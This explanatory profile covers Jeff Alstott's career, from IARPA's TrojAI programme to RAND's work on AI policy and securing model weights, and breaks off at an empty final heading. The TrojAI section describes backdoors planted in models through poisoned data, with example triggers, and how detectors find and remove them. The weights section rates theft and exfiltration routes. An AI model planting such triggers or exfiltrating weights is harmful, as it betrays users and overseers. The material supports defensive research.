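# Jeff Alstott: government career, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and work on AI security

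## From network science to IARPA and the White House

Jeff Alstott is a network scientist who managed research programmes for the US intelligence community, worked on technology policy at the White House, and then moved to RAND, a nonprofit that researches public policy. Alstott founded and directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), and Sella Nevo directs its successor, the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), according to RAND's *Staff* page. Anyone who describes Alstott as the director of CAST is confusing the two centres.

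Alstott held government posts at three institutions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's in-house body for national security policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. Alstott's later work at RAND deals with frontier models, which are AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. It also deals with compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, and with protecting frontier models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it once its architecture is known.

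The fullest account of Alstott's career is SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, but it gives no dates for his posts. Two shorter conference biographies, IDGA's *Dr. Jeffrey Alstott* and Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*, share whole phrases with it. All three probably come from one text, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Official documents give dates for some of the posts.

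### Complex networks and the powerlaw package

According to SCAI, Alstott has a bachelor's degree and an MBA from Indiana University and a doctorate from the University of Cambridge on complex networks, which are systems of many connected parts, such as the neurons of a brain. The only dated record from that period is a software paper, *powerlaw* (Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz, 2013), which presents a free package for the Python programming language. It lists Alstott's affiliations as Cambridge's Brain Mapping Unit and the US National Institute of Mental Health.

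The package tests whether data follow a power law, a distribution in which the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a positive constant. Probability falls slowly enough as x grows that very large values remain realistically possible, a property statisticians call a heavy tail. The standard deviation is undefined if α is below 3, and the mean is also undefined if α is below 2. Researchers have reported power laws in city populations, earthquakes and many other phenomena, sometimes on weak evidence. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) assembled a complete procedure for testing such claims and applied it to twenty-four data sets that others had thought followed a power law. They ruled out a power law for some of them.

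Alstott and colleagues wrote software that runs this procedure in a few commands. To estimate where the tail begins, it fits a power law starting from each distinct value in the data and keeps the starting point that gives the smallest gap between the fitted and observed curves. It then estimates α for the data above that point and compares the power law with rival distributions by calculating which makes the data more likely.

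The paper's example of US electricity blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by the number of people affected, shows why each step matters. The search put the start of the tail at 230 and α at 2.27. A fit forced to start at 1 gave an α of 1.22 and a gap between the curve and the data six times as large. But even the better fit was not significantly better than an exponential curve (p = 0.152), so there is little reason to call the tail heavy. Word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, perhaps the best-known example of a power law, fit a lognormal, another heavy-tailed curve, about as well as a power law.

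The package appeals to users because it lets them apply existing statistical methods properly without the considerable programming skill this used to take. Its code is public, handles many rival distributions, and lets users add their own. The paper also argues that because real data are noisy, any exact theoretical curve will fail a strict test if there are enough data. Alstott and colleagues think it is more useful to ask which of the plausible curves describes the data best.

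The biographies are the only source for the next stage of Alstott's career. They list work for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the World Bank and the University of Chicago, without job titles or years.

### Programme manager at IARPA

According to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a programme manager develops an idea for solving an intelligence problem, sets the goals, tests and milestones, and oversees the outside teams that do the research, including their contracts and budgets. Managers serve limited terms because a typical programme lasts three to five years. In December 2020 IARPA listed DIVA, FOCUS and TrojAI under Alstott. The earliest dated official document that names Alstott as a programme manager is the TrojAI call for proposals of May 2019, so the public record covers at least about a year and a half of Alstott's time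 in the job.

Alstott took over two of the three programmes from others. DIVA began under Terry Adams, who briefed prospective bidders in *Deep Intermodal Video Analytics* (2016). It funded software that finds the few seconds of security video in which someone performs a specified activity, such as loading a heavy object into a vehicle. Work started in September 2017. According to IARPA's *DIVA*, the target was to detect 75 per cent of activities while raising a false alarm only two per cent of the time. *From Leaderboard to Operations* (Ravichandran, 2022) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scored the systems on 37 kinds of activity, comparing the share each system missed with its rate of false alarms. IARPA reported that the detectors found more than twice as many instances as a group of crowdsourced workers, though trained security staff would be harder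 to beat. The trade association AFCEA later reported, in *IARPA's Artificial Intelligence Analyzes Behaviors*, that the programme had nearly reached its target.

FOCUS, short for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings, dealt with human judgement. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification* for FOCUS (2017) listed Paul Lehner as the contact; by 2020, IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* listed Alstott as the manager. A counterfactual forecast states what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Every review of an intelligence failure depends on one. For example, a reviewer who concludes that analysts should have double-checked their assumptions is forecasting that doing so would have prevented the mistake. Almost nobody had measured how often such conclusions are right, which is difficult because history cannot be rerun.

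The programme therefore moved the question into complex simulations, where IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes. A simulation can be rerun with one decision changed to show what would have happened, so the programme could measure the accuracy of the methods it was testing. IARPA says FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. Nobody can directly check how far skill in a simulation carries over to real intelligence failures, because real events cannot be rerun.

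### TrojAI: looking for hidden behaviour in finished models

TrojAI is the programme most clearly Alstott's. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for proposals issued with IARPA, names him as programme manager. A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker deliberately puts into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the call's example, an attacker targets software that reads traffic signs by adding a few pictures to its training data of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit sign". The network learns from these labels to treat a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong. The attacker can later put a sticky note on a real stop sign to make a self-driving car drive through the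 junction.

Modern data sets are too large for anyone to vet, which makes it hard to protect a model by guarding its training data. Many users also download a model that strangers have trained and adapt it to their own purpose, and a trojan can survive that adaptation. The call was therefore for software that takes a finished model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. The software could not look at the training data, rely on a person's judgement at test time, or try every possible trigger by brute force.

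NIST tested the detectors blind. It trained thousands of models, about half of them with trojans, and released some with labels showing which had trojans. It kept the rest on its own machines and ran each team's detector on them without a network connection. According to the call, the first stage would have about 1,000 public models and 100 hidden ones, and each detector would have 24 hours for the whole hidden set, or about fifteen minutes per model. Later rounds were harder, and in a few of them teams had only one clean model and one with a trojan to learn from.

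The call specified the log score as its measure of accuracy. If a detector gives probability p that a model has a trojan, it scores −log(p) when there is one and −log(1 − p) when there is not. A perfect score is zero, a detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69, and one that is certain and wrong scores infinity. The rule rewards honest probabilities, but according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities and learned to trim the extreme ones, which improved the score without improving detection. The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

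Two approaches performed best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when there are clean and poisoned examples to compare, but it becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would flip the model's answers. It needs far more compute, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds.

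Both approaches raised false alarms, partly because clean models also pick up bad shortcuts. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as if someone had planted it. Detectors also tended to fit the round they were built for, and moving from images to language took substantial new work. NIST warned on its leaderboard that the results do not indicate how good a detector is in general.

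In a 2024 trojan-detection round on language models, four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0, but the test set held only twelve models and the triggers were easy to find. For example, a model trained on the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given its first word. When evaluators ran the same four detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. Detectors had held up better in an earlier round on question answering, with a median loss of less than 0.05 on weaker trojans.

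Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the trigger's success rate that it eliminated by the share of the model's normal accuracy that it preserved. A repair that halves the trigger's success rate and keeps 90 per cent of the accuracy scores 0.45. The best score among the language-model results that Reese and colleagues reproduce is about 0.52. They conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that large language models present a "security crisis", because there are too many possible text triggers to search. The largest models in the programme had nine billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Because Reese and colleagues ran or worked on the programme, their admissions of failure are more persuasive than their claims of success.

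Alstott's share of this work can be judged from its dates. The 2019 call included the choice of problem, the restriction to finished models and the blind tests. The work on large language models and on removing trojans came after IARPA extended the programme in 2022. Kristopher Reese was the programme's manager by the time of the final report.

### The White House and the National Science Foundation

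SCAI's biography of Alstott lists two White House posts, Director for Technology and National Security at the NSC and Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks at OSTP. The Aspen Security Forum also gives the NSC title, but only SCAI gives the exact OSTP title. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* offers some outside support for the posts, citing a Politico report that Alstott worked at both offices under the Biden administration alongside Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in July 2022. The two men therefore overlapped sometime between January 2021 and the middle of 2022. Alstott's starting and leaving dates are less certain.

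The titles sound more senior than the posts were. A director at the NSC is a staff member, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that another official was appointed to the same title on loan from the State Department. Alstott may have been on a similar loan, since the Aspen Security Forum gives the NSC title and then describes Alstott as a member of the intelligence community. A former OSTP official told the policy newsletter Statecraft that the office "has no formal power" and controls no budget. People in such posts can have a great deal of influence through drafting and persuasion, but the titles don't show which policies Alstott influenced.

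Alstott's role at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, is much better documented. He is the programme officer named in NSF's *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)*, a June 2023 call for proposals with an expected budget of $30 million. APTO funds models that predict how capable a technology will become, how much of it industry will produce and how widely people will use it. The models should also capture causes, so that officials can estimate the effect of extra investment. Simple trend lines cannot provide that estimate, but the call suggests them as a benchmark for the models to beat.

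APTO's method of judging forecasts is similar to TrojAI's. Researchers build a model on data up to a certain year, have it predict outcomes at least five years later, and score its probabilities with measures such as cross-entropy, also called the log score. Because the outcomes are already known, researchers can tune a model to them, even by accident, so the call also recommends building a model on one set of technologies and testing it on another. NSF later made the first awards, worth up to $51.4 million over five years, to five organisations. In April 2025, SCAI described Alstott as running the NSF programme while directing TASP at RAND.

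## Founding TASP and the dispute over the 2023 executive order

TASP began under RAND's president, Jason Matheny, whose career had been much like Alstott's but at a more senior level. According to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), Matheny directed IARPA, founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and led White House policy on technology and national security before he became RAND's president.

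TASP's exact founding date is unclear. RAND counts it among the first centres in its Global and Emerging Risks division but gives no year. Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) shows that the chair, Maggie Hassan, introduced Alstott as a senior information scientist without mentioning a centre. TASP certainly existed by August 2024, the date of a gift described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. It may be older, since RAND was already recruiting for a fellowship of almost the same name in 2023.

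According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a TASP working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), TASP studied how powerful dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, change international competition and the threats countries face. It then developed policies and technical measures to make the United States, its allies and the wider world more secure. The paper combines the two kinds of work, setting out six ways for states to check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes.

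The centre also trained people for policy jobs through the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider, Matheny said that fellows choose how to spend about 80 per cent of their time and spend the rest on analysis for policymakers. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, a listing on an effective altruism website, invited undergraduates through mid-career professionals to apply for fellowships that usually lasted six months and could be renewed up to three years. In a job advertisement, RAND wrote, without giving numbers, that TASP's alumni had gone on to the NSC, the Commerce and Defense departments, Congress, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

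### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for the launch of a technology policy training programme at RAND, apparently this fellowship. Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe.

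Matheny had discretion over how to spend the gifts. Open Philanthropy had been "impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security", according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. The first gift appears in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and the largest in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

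| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Launch a technology policy training programme and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund | Good Ventures |
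| 2024, month not given | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP itself | Good Ventures |

These five gifts total $29.5 million. Open Philanthropy also funded biosecurity research at RAND. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported a May 2023 gift of $10 million for this research, while an undated Open Philanthropy grant record lists $14 million. Even with the lower figure, RAND received about $26 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, roughly 7 per cent of its annual revenue, which Schneider put at over $350 million. TASP probably depended on donors much more than RAND as a whole did. Baker and colleagues list ten philanthropic supporters of the centre's work, along with income from operations.

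Their paper also includes RAND's assurance that donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". This covers only conclusions, and donors can still affect which subjects RAND has the money to study. Matheny made a similar distinction to Schneider about the government clients who pay for RAND's research: "they own the question. We own the results."

### Politico's article of October 2023

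Politico argued in an October article that Open Philanthropy had built a network in Washington that was steering AI policy towards long-term catastrophic risks. Most of the article was about congressional fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute. It also described Alstott as "a well-known effective altruist" and reported on an email he had sent.

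On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups established by eBay's founder. He attached a detailed proposal for Congress to require licences for advanced AI and wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had received it. He described the proposal as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. Politico noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million the same month.

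RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday confirmed the contents of the email. He said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final, and that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence RAND's recommendations.

The email is good evidence that Alstott was privately promoting a particular law to Congress, but it gives little reason to think a donor was behind it. Politico produced no document or witness showing that Open Philanthropy had asked for the proposal, and a detailed plan that had reached 40 staff by 19 April was probably under way before that month's gift. Open Philanthropy's influence more likely came from choosing whom to fund. It backed Matheny because it admired his record, and he spent the money on more research and more trained people in a field they both considered important. RAND's rules against donors influencing its findings would not prevent this, because nobody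 would have to change a finding.

The critics Politico quoted had two main worries. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had financial ties to Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress, unaware of its advisers' conflicts of interest, would neglect the harm AI was already doing. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it. Their disagreement makes it harder to explain Alstott's proposal as a favour to both companies.

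Matheny had a closer tie to Anthropic. In September 2023 he joined the trust that chooses some of the company's board members. Hiday said RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that his term would end that December.

Lazzaro (2023), summarising the article in Fortune, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". But much of the network was public, since Horizon listed fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Alstott's proposal is a better example of something kept from public view.

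There is stronger evidence for calling Matheny an effective altruist than for calling Alstott one. In a 2017 speech quoted in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, Matheny talked about opportunities in government that "we should be picking as effective altruists". Politico quoted no such statement from Alstott. VentureBeat described Alstott and his four co-authors on RAND's report on model weights as strongly connected to the movement, but of the five, it quoted only Sella Nevo expressing enthusiasm for effective altruism.

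Politico also overstated the effect of Alstott's Senate testimony that September. It wrote that the message "landed with its intended audience" and quoted Senator Mitt Romney as saying that Alstott and other witnesses had underscored the fright in his soul. But the transcript shows that before any witness spoke, Romney had said he was "in the camp of being more terrified about AI", and Hassan had agreed.

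### What the executive order required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rule applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. These companies had to keep the government informed about their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected those weights. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

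The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, or single calculations such as a multiplication or an addition. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (roughly the same thing as weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so its developer would have to report it. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, although the two models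 would probably be almost equally capable. Training operations are easy to estimate in advance, but they are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

The rule did not set a minimum standard of security or let the government block a model's release.

### RAND's part in drafting the order

According to VentureBeat, a second Politico article in December 2023 named RAND researchers as key influences on these requirements. Republican senator Ted Cruz gave more detail in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) and covered in the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rule. Cruz also wrote that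 Matheny had acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped with the drafting.

RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked.

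Nevo, then director of RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that Politico's tone was conspiratorial and that advising policymakers is RAND's job. According to Nevo, the Meselson Center had not known about the order, and companies had already agreed to protect model weights in voluntary commitments to the White House months before RAND's report on the subject. That timing is a good reason to doubt that the report inspired the order's provisions on weights. But Nevo was speaking for the Meselson Center, so the denial does not settle what Alstott contributed.

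Both sides therefore agree that RAND staff helped but disagree about how much. Cruz's letter relies on Politico for the details of the drafting, so it does not independently confirm Politico's account. It is also openly partisan, presenting the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans.

Alstott's own public proposals offer another way to judge the influence. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), the written testimony for the September hearing, Alstott made six recommendations:

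- The government should require owners of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation.
- Developers of frontier models should have to protect them from theft. Alstott suggested applying this to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- Independent assessors should review these models before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Models that failed could be held back.
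- Companies and government should have a legally safe way to share safety and security problems.
- Companies selling gene synthesis services or machines should have to check who their customers are.
- Someone should screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease.

Alstott did not mention licences in his testimony, but his third recommendation would work much like a licensing system. He was therefore arguing in public for something similar to the April proposal, five months after asking for secrecy about it.

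Alstott cited the figure of 10^26 in his testimony six weeks before it appeared in the order. This fits Politico's account, though other advisers could easily have chosen the same round number. Alstott described the figure as several times larger than any AI system made before, so it was a natural threshold for a rule aimed at the next generation of models.

Cruz exaggerated in claiming that the order captured all six recommendations. Alstott probably influenced Section 4, but the strongest proposals were left out. Alstott wanted the government to require good security, and also wanted independent assessments that could stop a release. The order only required companies to describe their existing security and share their test results. The reason may be partly legal, since a president can use an executive order only to exercise powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted.

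President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, according to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. As of late 2026, federal policy on frontier models rests on a June 2026 executive order that sets up a voluntary testing framework, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The 2026 order does not formally require a licence or government clearance before release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains.

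## The report on securing AI model weights

Alstott told the Senate in 2023 that developers should have to protect frontier models from theft, and he helped write two RAND reports on how to do it. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Alstott and Jason Matheny wrote the 2023 interim report. RAND released the final report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. Its authors, in order, are Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Bradley and Alstott.

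The final report came from RAND's Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and emerging technologies, rather than from TASP. RAND does not say who wrote which part. Alstott is listed last, but that doesn't show what he contributed, since the last author is the supervisor in some fields and the smallest contributor in others.

### Why weights come first

An AI company has many secrets worth stealing, including its code, training data and model designs. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they hold the result of everything the company spent on training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model without stealing it takes similar resources, plus the data and know-how. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run it,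 which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Weights are also easier to protect than most of the alternatives. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites. But the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few people need to read them directly, because customers and most researchers only send the model an input and get an output back.

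RAND acknowledges that there is no point in guarding a copy of a model whose developers have published the weights, since anyone can download it. Its advice is therefore valuable only as long as private models have dangerous abilities that public ones lack. RAND left open which models should stay private.

### How the team rated the attacks

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for the government's national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats. The team also reviewed academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

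From these sources it compiled a list of attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. A vector went on the list if it met any one of three conditions:

- There was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work.
- Several experts testified that real cases existed but were not public.

The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories. Fifteen are conventional cyberattacks in four categories: running unauthorised code, compromising login credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other 23 are attacks specific to AI, access to protected data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means exploiting people. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another.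 A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a dishonest employee.

The team then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. Each point covers 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. Experts gave estimates, commented on drafts and then debated the scores in workshops. These scores determined much of the advice. For example, one of the human intelligence vectors scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for the five grades of attacker, from weakest to strongest. Because the third grade is the weakest to score above 1, the defences against that vector belong in the third security level.

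The scores depend on the experts' judgement. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and the published figures are the team's estimates of the central opinion, not strict averages. The team rejected opinions that known cases contradicted. Experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Because states' best operations may never become public, RAND thinks its scores may understate the danger.

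Treating a score of 1 as negligible is also a problem, because each score describes a single operation and attackers can try again. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of working, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). The scores are more useful for comparing threats than for calculating a company's risk.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind a single operation and calls these grades operational capacities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), also includes the definitions.

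| Grade | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions | One year | $10 million | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies |
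| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

RAND put insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the necessary measures differ. The grouping is awkward because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate but may already have access to the weights.

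The most capable countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

### Five levels of defence

Each security level should stop the attackers of the same number, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 consists of basic precautions. Staff need a second form of identification as well as a password, the company usually installs software updates within two weeks, and it records who opens the weights. RAND considers this enough to stop amateurs but few other attackers.

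At SL2, the company applies standard good practice everywhere. It encrypts the weights and keeps them only on servers. Staff need a physical security key to access them, and outside specialists test the defences. This should stop most professional hackers who are not set on breaching this particular company. It does not cover insiders, who remain one of the biggest risks.

SL3 adds protection against insiders and organised crime. The company stores the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff can use them only through systems that make copying difficult. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make full copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and employees with access to the weights undergo extensive screening every six months. The company maintains two independent layers of defence, and each should hold even if the other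 fails completely.

Security at SL4 interferes much more with ordinary work. The weights stay on isolated machines, and hardware limits how much data can leave. The company uses confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a chip is processing it. The experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The number of independent layers rises to four. The security team has about 100 people and can veto product decisions.

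SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. Except when the model is serving users, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, behind armed guards, and nobody works with them alone. To serve users, the company would run the model inside tamper-proof devices that return its answers but cannot release the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. In its summary, it gave five years as an example of how long the most advanced measures might take to develop and deploy. It also expected companies to need help from the national security agencies, such as advice on tamper-proofing, lists of trusted suppliers and support against foreign spies. RAND listed eight urgent priorities, including reducing the number of people with access to the weights and keeping all copies of them in a few monitored systems, and judged most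 of the eight feasible within about a year. No frontier company had fully carried out the list.

Some of the experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought SL3 was enough against everyone. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. But even an imperfect defence can be worth having. A company that reached SL4 would probably stop most standard state operations, which are far more common, and force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations for the theft.

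### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps defenders because they take longer to copy than a password or a design. Copying one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, so an intruder could finish over a weekend. At 100 kilobytes a second it takes about 116 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run their own code on a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years.

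But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models can work reasonably well after compression to four bits per weight, and a fraction of the weights may be enough for dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its real size, which reduces the 116 days to less than 12.

The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought companies could impose them with little effect on legitimate use, while others considered them both ineffective and very damaging. For SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected installation each year should total no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes (roughly 400 tokens of text) a second. That might be enough for one server answering a few people at a time, but not for a data centre serving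 thousands. RAND allows a protected installation to be either, and says more research is needed to set the threshold properly.

These limits do little to stop distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. RAND included distillation among its 38 vectors. It recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns of questions and block the accounts responsible, but warned that defences specific to AI were less reliable than most of its other measures. Distillation weakens the case for guarding weights but does not remove it, because an imitator still has to train a model and gets only an approximation of the one a thief would get.

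### How AI companies use the levels

RAND designed its levels partly for AI companies' safety policies. In these policies, companies promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous, but in 2024 the policies lacked concrete plans for security. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its policy the following February. The April 2026 version sets a standard called Security Level 2+ for the risk of people misusing its models, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This standard is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND assigns these attackers to SL3, which Google DeepMind did not adopt.

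The standard also has exceptions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company go ahead with a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models, even if theirs is also weak.

Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some protections, including one of RAND's security levels, sensible only if its competitors adopt them too. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic names SL4 in its industry recommendations and wants companies to guard against even their own chief executives. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has a separate chapter of industry recommendations.

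Anthropic explained the change by citing RAND's conclusion that robust protection against states was not currently possible and would need government help. RAND had meant this conclusion as a reason to start work early, but it also helped Anthropic justify a weaker commitment.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which remain in force, belong to a separate scale from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. Companies have said more about which RAND levels they recommend than about which they have reached, so it is hard to tell how far the report has improved security in practice. RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard, so companies have no official test to pass.

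### Plans for highly secure data centres

In a later essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, members of the team behind the weights report proposed a way to reach SL5. They argued that the market alone would not provide enough security, because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. They also criticised OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

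The essay proposes that the US government first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that could run models but not carry out their main training. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

The writers wanted the country to have the option of SL5, even if it didn't use it immediately. This answers the objection that nobody yet knows which models will need so much protection, but the full-scale centres would still be a very expensive precaution. The pilot sites are easier to justify because they would test the technology and could provide emergency protection for a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

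### From weights to algorithmic insights

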